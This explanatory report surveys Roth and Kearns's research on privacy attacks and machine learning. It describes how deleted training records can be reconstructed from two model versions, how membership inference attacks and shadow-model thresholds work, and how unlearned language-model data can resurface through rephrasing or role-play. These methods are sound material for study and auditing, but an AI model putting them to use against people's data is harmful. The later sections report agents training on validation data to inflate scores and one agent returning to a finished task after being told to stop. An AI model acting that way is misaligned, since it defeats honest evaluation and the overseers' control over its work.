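For example, suppose a firm predicts pay from experience for four people. Relative to some reference point, they have −3, −1, 1 and 3 years of experience and earn −3, −1, 1 and 13 thousand dollars. The best-fitting line has an intercept of 2.5 and a slope of 2.5. The fourth person asks the firm to delete their data, and the new line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The matrix C contains the number of people, 4, and the sum of the squared years, 20, with zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the change in intercept, 2.5, by 4 gives 10, and multiplying the change in slope, 1.5, by 20 gives 30.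 Dividing 30 by 10 gives the deleted person's experience, 3. The 10 is also the amount by which the new line underestimates that person's pay. The line predicts 3, so the person earned 13.

An outsider doesn't know C but can estimate it from the sample. The equation also shows that the people most at risk are those the new model predicts badly, because deleting them changes the model more. If the new model predicts the deleted person perfectly, the bracket is zero and the two models are identical.

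Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on income data from New York, California and Texas. It reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models, even though those models explained only about 28 to 35 percent of the variation in income. The attack was less exact on models that sort people into two income levels, but it still recovered many records closely. On small images of digits, clothes and objects, it produced pictures that resembled the deleted ones.

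The person's deletion request created the risk, as the linear models had seemed safe before it. Bertran and colleagues also tried membership inference on those original models, which tests only whether a given record was in the training data, and a leading attack did little better than guessing.

The attack needs the weights of both versions of the model, which many companies keep secret. The experiments also deleted only one person's record at a time. By the same algebra, deleting several people's records at once gives the attacker a weighted mixture of them, which is harder to separate.

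Differential privacy would prevent this kind of reconstruction. Suppose the company trains each version with an epsilon of 0.5. The deleted person's record influenced only the first version, so using it can make any pair of models at most 1.65 times as likely as if the company had never used it. For people who stay, the epsilons add up. Retraining after each of 20 deletions would produce 21 versions and a total epsilon of 10.5, which is very weak protection. To keep the total low, a company would have to retrain less often or add more noise each time.

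Deleting one person's data can expose the people whose data remains. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a published median. Suppose five people earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, so the median is 50. If the top earner's record is deleted and the median is defined as the lower of the two middle values, it becomes 40, which reveals another person's income. They also constructed a task that an algorithm can solve once with differential privacy. If the algorithm instead retrains after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can recover almost the whole dataset. Differential privacy across all the releases would prevent this, but for some tasks it greatly reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker rule, under which a series of deletions may reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond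 what the first model and the deleted records already reveal.

Later studies found similar leaks in larger models. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker can reconstruct deleted images better by comparing the original and updated models than by using the original alone. *TRACE* (2026) extends the attack to text deleted from language models. The attack requires the old version of the model, which companies often keep for audits or in case an update fails.

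Deleting data from a language model can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the information in place. Retraining the model from scratch is rarely practical, so developers use methods that approximate it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that the information may also survive outside the model, for example in an AI agent's memory, or return with a later update. They conclude that tests of the model alone can't establish that the information is gone.

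### What reached AWS products

The clearest connection between the scholars and a product is AWS's service cards, public summaries of a service's uses, tests and limits. AWS (2022) published the first three that November, for face matching, reading identity documents and speech transcription. Kearns told Reuters that the decision to publish them followed privacy and fairness audits of Amazon's software, according to VentureBeat. In their 2023 essay, he and Roth describe the transcription tests as AWS's work and refer readers to the card for details. The essay shows that they knew the work well and spoke for it, but not which tests, if any, they designed, or whether any of their papers shaped the cards.

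Kearns also discussed the cards and AWS Clean Rooms in TWIML AI's *Responsible AI in the Generative Era with Michael Kearns*, a podcast episode that AWS sponsored. Clean Rooms lets companies analyze pooled data without showing each other the underlying records. AWS (2023) previewed a differential privacy feature for it in November, and AWS (2024) opened the feature to all customers the following April. The feature adds noise to query results and tracks how much of the privacy budget remains. AWS credits its own developers with the software that generates the noise, and its documentation doesn't mention Roth or Kearns. Roth's standing in the field makes it plausible that he had some influence on the feature, but differential privacy was widely known by then.

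In late 2025 AWS added synthetic data to Clean Rooms. Roth had also published on synthetic data with Amazon colleagues. Unlike RAP, which builds whole records to match noisy statistics, Clean Rooms samples most values from the original data and uses a model to fill in the column that customers want to predict. Customers can set epsilon anywhere from 0.0001 to 10, according to AWS's *MLSyntheticDataParameters*. The guarantee is very weak at 10, since one person's data could make a result about 22,000 times as likely.

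Clean Rooms also scores how well the synthetic data resists membership inference. Roth, Kearns and four colleagues had published a membership inference attack in 2023. It estimates how confident a model should be about each record if the model was not trained on that record, and flags records on which the model is more confident. In a test on an image classifier, 97 percent of the flagged records were training data, according to Amazon Science's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*. But AWS's *MembershipInferenceAttackScore* lists only one attack, a different one based on the distance from a record to its closest match. Amazon Science also reports that Amazon's fraud-prevention teams train models with differential privacy, but does not link this to either scholar.

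Research at the University of Oxford has had a documented influence on AWS. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a fairness measure called conditional demographic disparity, which AWS included in SageMaker Clarify, its tool for detecting bias in data and models. The measure compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted within each relevant category, then averages the differences. Suppose one university department admits half of its applicants and another admits a tenth, and each admits men and women at the same rate. If most men apply to the first and most women to the second, women will make up a larger share of the rejections than of the acceptances overall, but the measure will be zero.

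In Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*, Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who is also an Amazon Scholar, says the measure got into Clarify after he found the paper while reviewing research for the team that built the product. He calls the measure his favorite in Clarify. No AWS source gives a similar account of any of Roth's papers being used in a product. Roth and Kearns describe the bias bounty as partly incubated at AWS, but no source shows AWS using it on its own services.

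## Testing language models and research agents, 2023 to 2026

Most of Roth's earlier methods suit models that make one narrow prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Language models produce open-ended text. In a 2023 Amazon Science essay, *Responsible AI in the generative era*, Kearns explained why this makes fairness and privacy harder to define.

A lender can require equal rates of wrongful rejection for men and women. For a language model, the nearest equivalent might be to refer to doctors as "he" and "she" equally often. But the rule should presumably also cover nurses, pilots and every other job, and it makes no sense if the doctor in the prompt has a beard. Privacy is harder because a model can reproduce someone's code with only the variable names changed, which a search for exact copies would miss. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible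 falsehoods. A model asked about Kearns's papers could list realistic titles of papers he never wrote.

Kearns suggested testing models separately for each sensitive use, filtering their outputs and checking their answers against trusted sources. Roth's Amazon papers from these years take up narrower questions that have measurable answers. (He also studied AI with university co-authors, as in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, from 2025.)

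### Detecting training data

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The simplest attack flags every record on which the model's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. This works poorly because some records are easy to classify. A classifier may be 99 percent confident about a clear photo of a banana that wasn't in its training data, while 80 percent confidence about a blurry photo of a rare bird would suggest that it was trained on that photo.

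A good attack therefore needs a different threshold for each record. Attackers usually set these thresholds by training "shadow models", which have the same design as the target model but learn from random subsets of similar data. They use the shadow models to estimate how confident such a model would be about a record with and without having trained on it. The best-known attack of this kind, LiRA, originally used between 64 and 256 shadow models, so it can take far more computation than training the target did.

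In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023), Bertran, Tang and colleagues replaced the shadow models with one model that predicts the thresholds. They collected records that the target was not trained on and measured its confidence in the correct label for each. They then trained the new model to predict, from a record alone, the threshold that this confidence would exceed only a small fraction α of the time.

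The second model learns these levels from a lopsided penalty called pinball loss. If it predicts q and the actual confidence is s, the penalty is (1 − α)(s − q) when q is too low and α(q − s) when q is too high. With α at 1 percent, the penalty for predicting too low is 99 times the penalty for predicting too high by the same amount. The average penalty is therefore lowest when q is the level that confidence stays below for 99 percent of similar records. In theory, the attack wrongly flags a fraction α of the records from outside the training data if they come from the same source as the records used to train the second model.

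The attack on a classifier trained on ImageNet took about 16 hours on graphics processors, or 128 hours including the search for good settings. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 97.45 percent of the images it flagged were training data, compared with 94.6 percent for LiRA with eight shadow models. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the figure was 63 percent, compared with 83 percent for LiRA. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the attack had too few images to learn from there, but shadow models also take little computing to train on small datasets.

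These percentages assume that half of the tested images come from the training data. They imply that the attack found about 38 percent of the ImageNet training images. If only one tested image in 100 came from the training data, only 28 percent of the images the attack flagged would be training images.

*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) reports another advantage of this approach: it still works on kinds of records missing from the attacker's own data. An auditor may need this when those records are too sensitive to train on.

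*Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (Zhang, Bertran and Roth, 2024) extended the attack to language models fine-tuned, or trained further, on a particular set of documents. The attack measures the probability the model assigns to a document's words, rather than its confidence in a label. Five small models together predict a threshold for each document. The attack was tested on Pythia-6.9b, which is more than 40 times the size of each small model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it found 7 percent of the training documents in a set of short news items, 19 percent in a set of Wikipedia text and 37 percent in a set of longer news articles. A single threshold for all documents found at most 0.3 percent at the same false-positive rate.

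The attack took about 6 percent of the computing time of the LiRA attacks it was compared with. To save computing, those used only four shadow models, each smaller than the target, so LiRA could probably do better with more. Even so, LiRA sometimes outperformed the new attack at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues compare their attack to a software unit test, because failing it is a clear warning but passing it does not rule out other leaks.

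The documents a language model saw in its original training, which typically goes through an enormous collection about once, are harder to identify. Researchers often score attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training document above a random outside one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters each to run LiRA at full strength. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

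Many earlier studies had reported scores of about 0.8, but they often compared training documents with documents written after the model's training ended, so an attack could succeed just by recognizing newer text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two sets on wording and, where they could, on date and quality. They tried 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best attack averaged 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the sets, some scores changed by as much as 0.42. *CheckMIABench* (2026), which found similar flaws in earlier tests, recommends that developers process all their data together and then set part of it aside, so that later tests have a fair comparison.

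Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such attacks can't give writers and publishers who sue AI companies proof that a model was trained on their work. Convincing evidence would have to show that the attack rarely gives a positive result for a model that never used the work. Checking this would require retraining a large model without the work, which nobody can do cheaply. They recommend other evidence, such as getting the model to reproduce the text, or planting unique made-up passages in the work before publishing it.

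This objection applies to Roth's attacks too. Their false-positive rate holds for records from the same source as the comparison data, and a newspaper's archive is not a random sample from a larger set of documents. A company that audits its own fine-tuned model is in a better position because it can set aside a random part of its documents before training to use for comparison.

### How far to trust an answer

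A developer can attach a confidence score to each of a language model's answers. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers scored at 70 percent are correct. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) argue that calibration is too weak a guarantee. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about state capitals and 100 about academic citations, all scored at 70 percent, and gets 95 of the capitals and 45 of the citations right. The scores are calibrated, since 140 of the 200 answers are correct, but they are far too low for capitals and far too high for citations.

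Multicalibration, an idea from fairness research, requires stated probabilities to match actual frequencies within many overlapping groups. Prompts, like images, have no columns to define groups by, so Detommaso and colleagues create groups in two ways. They turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and group similar prompts. They also ask the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt and, for each question, group the prompts that get a "yes".

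The method needs a modest set of answers that people have marked as good or bad. The basic algorithm rounds the scores to a grid and finds the group and score with the largest error, giving more weight to larger sets of answers. It changes those scores to the actual rate of correct answers, then searches again because correcting one group can introduce errors in another that overlaps with it. With an error tolerance of α, it stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. The corrections also make the scores more accurate. In the example, giving capitals 95 percent and citations 45 percent lowers the average squared error from 0.21 to about 0.15.

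A group may contain only a few answers with any exact score, so the algorithm can overfit. One remedy in the paper is to correct all of a group's scores at or below a given value together, so each correction uses more data. Detommaso and colleagues report substantial improvements over existing methods in calibration and accuracy, across several language models and question-answering datasets. But the guarantee covers only the groups the developer has thought of, and it assumes that later prompts resemble the marked ones.

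Another way to catch hallucinations is to check whether the documents a chatbot has retrieved support its answer. In *Auto-GDA*, Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do this, using practice answers that a large model wrote and other models helped to label. The best checker's average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.88. It performed about as well as GPT-4o in a tenth of the time, but each new kind of material needs its own checker.

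### Research agents and reused benchmarks

AI agents can now run machine-learning experiments on their own, and may try hundreds of models on the same validation set, a holdout set used for choosing between models. In theory this should cause overfitting, the problem that Roth and his colleagues designed the reusable holdout to solve in 2015. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) examine why overfitting seldom happens in practice. Human researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years. When researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, models scored lower, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. A study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions also found little serious overfitting.

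Their proposed explanation is that successful methods are short to describe. An expert can rebuild a good model from a few choices, such as the type of network and how fast it learns. A description that short has little room for the quirks of a particular validation set. Agents make this testable, because a fresh agent knows nothing of an earlier run except what its prompt contains. The first test works like this:

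1. An "explorer" agent repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and sees its score on the validation set.
2. Each time the explorer sets a new best score, a "compressor" agent describes the method in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh "reproducer" agent gets only that description and the training data, and builds a model from them.

All the agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Some descriptions were in ordinary English, but one for a small language model began "12L 768 6h128", which gave the model's number of layers, its width and the layout of one component. There were 41 new best scores across the eight tasks. Reproducers given 32-token descriptions beat, matched or came within 5 percent of the explorer's score in 38 of these cases, and the total was the same with 64 tokens. Reproducers given a blank description did only about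 as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short descriptions did contain useful information. In a further test with the language model, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at 8.

The second test limits the explorer's feedback after each attempt to one bit, which indicates whether the new model beat the previous best. The bias bounty design protects its holdout set in a similar way. With this limited feedback, the explorer did at least as well on fresh data as it had with full scores on all eight tasks.

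One-bit feedback also allows a proof. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on n validation examples is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the search could have ended in any of N models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. Here N is limited, because the explorer's choices depend on the validation set only through the yes-or-no answers. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so with T attempts, the j-th improvement can come about in at most

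N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

ways, the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining attempts. Allowing a failure probability of δ_j for each improvement and solving for ε gives a margin of error of

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n)).

Bertran and colleagues allow 50 attempts and 7 improvements, with 5,000 validation examples and 95 percent confidence overall, so each δ_j is 0.05/7. For the first improvement, N₁ is 1 and the margin is 2.4 percentage points. For the seventh, N₇ is about 14 million, but the margin is only 4.7 points because it depends on the logarithm of N. The limits on attempts and improvements must be set before the search begins.

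The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for the short descriptions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many 32-token prompts that the margin for 5,000 examples is about 20 points. The evidence from the first test is therefore mainly experimental.

The table shows the results of both tests. The margins use a sharper formula that applies only to tasks scored by accuracy. Each margin is for the last model the search selected.

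| Task | Best scores matched from 32 tokens | Validation accuracy with one-bit feedback | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (synthetic data) | 4 of 4 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Income, from census data | 4 of 4 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Sentiment of text | 4 of 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 point |
| ImageNet | 5 of 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 of 8 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |
| Image generation | 5 of 5 | – | – |
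| Predicting which answers people prefer | 4 of 4 | – | – |
| Language modeling | 5 of 5 | – | – |

On the five tasks with margins, accuracy on a holdout set that no agent could see was within 1.9 points of validation accuracy.

If the explanation is right, an overfitted model should not survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximize the validation score by any means and let them open the validation data. On some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on the untouched holdout set. Reproducers, this time with 128 tokens, fell more than 5 percent short of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The test therefore detected overfitting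 with 100 percent sensitivity and 91 percent specificity.

This was an easy case, as the paper partly acknowledges. The reproducers had no validation data, so they couldn't have copied the trick even if the prompt had described it. Overfitting in ordinary research is subtler. Two leading models may differ by less than a percentage point, and a test with a 5 percent threshold would not detect a spurious lead that small.

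The first test also certifies only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's original. Both tests assume that the agents had no other knowledge of the validation set, but most of the datasets are public, and parts of them may have been in Claude's training data. Bertran and colleagues think this had little effect, since the explorers improved gradually and very short prompts failed. They say that only datasets newer than the model would address the concern more directly. Training runs on graphics processors had a limit of 5 to 10 minutes, which may have favored simple methods.

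### AI in Kearns and Roth's own proofs

Kearns and Roth have also used agents for their own mathematics. Their March 2026 Amazon Science essay, *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, describes writing a 50-page paper in three weeks the previous summer, work that would normally have taken months. The paper is about a network of learning programs that each have access to only some columns of a shared dataset. Kearns and Roth already knew roughly how the proofs should go. They described the steps in ordinary technical English, and the AI filled in the details and wrote them up formally. It also proved a small result they hadn't known about, which simplified one of the main arguments. They write that the AI contributed key ideas to later papers.

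Kearns and Roth estimate that the AI's proofs were right about three-quarters of the time. If a paper needed ten such proofs and the errors were independent, all ten would be right on the first try only about 6 percent of the time. An expert can often find a mistake and get the AI to fix it, but someone who misses it may build on a false result. The estimate is based on the tools they had used by early 2026, and AI has become much better at mathematics since. The agents also wasted time. One kept returning to a finished side project after Kearns and Roth told it to stop, and the agents could lose hours on something as trivial as printing a loop counter.

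Their main worry about training is that PhD students who get proofs from an AI may never develop the judgment they need to use it well, because students learn which approaches are promising by struggling through proofs for years. They suggest having young researchers write some papers without AI, much as schools teach arithmetic without calculators, and perhaps teaching the use of AI separately.

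Kearns and Roth also worry about peer review, which they see mainly as a way to direct researchers' limited attention to the most promising work. AI makes it easy to produce polished papers that are wrong or dull, and reviewers must work hard to spot them. Submissions to machine-learning conferences have multiplied, and some poor papers have got surprisingly far before anyone noticed. As a short-term remedy, they propose that software check the proofs so that reviewers can spend their time judging whether a result is interesting.
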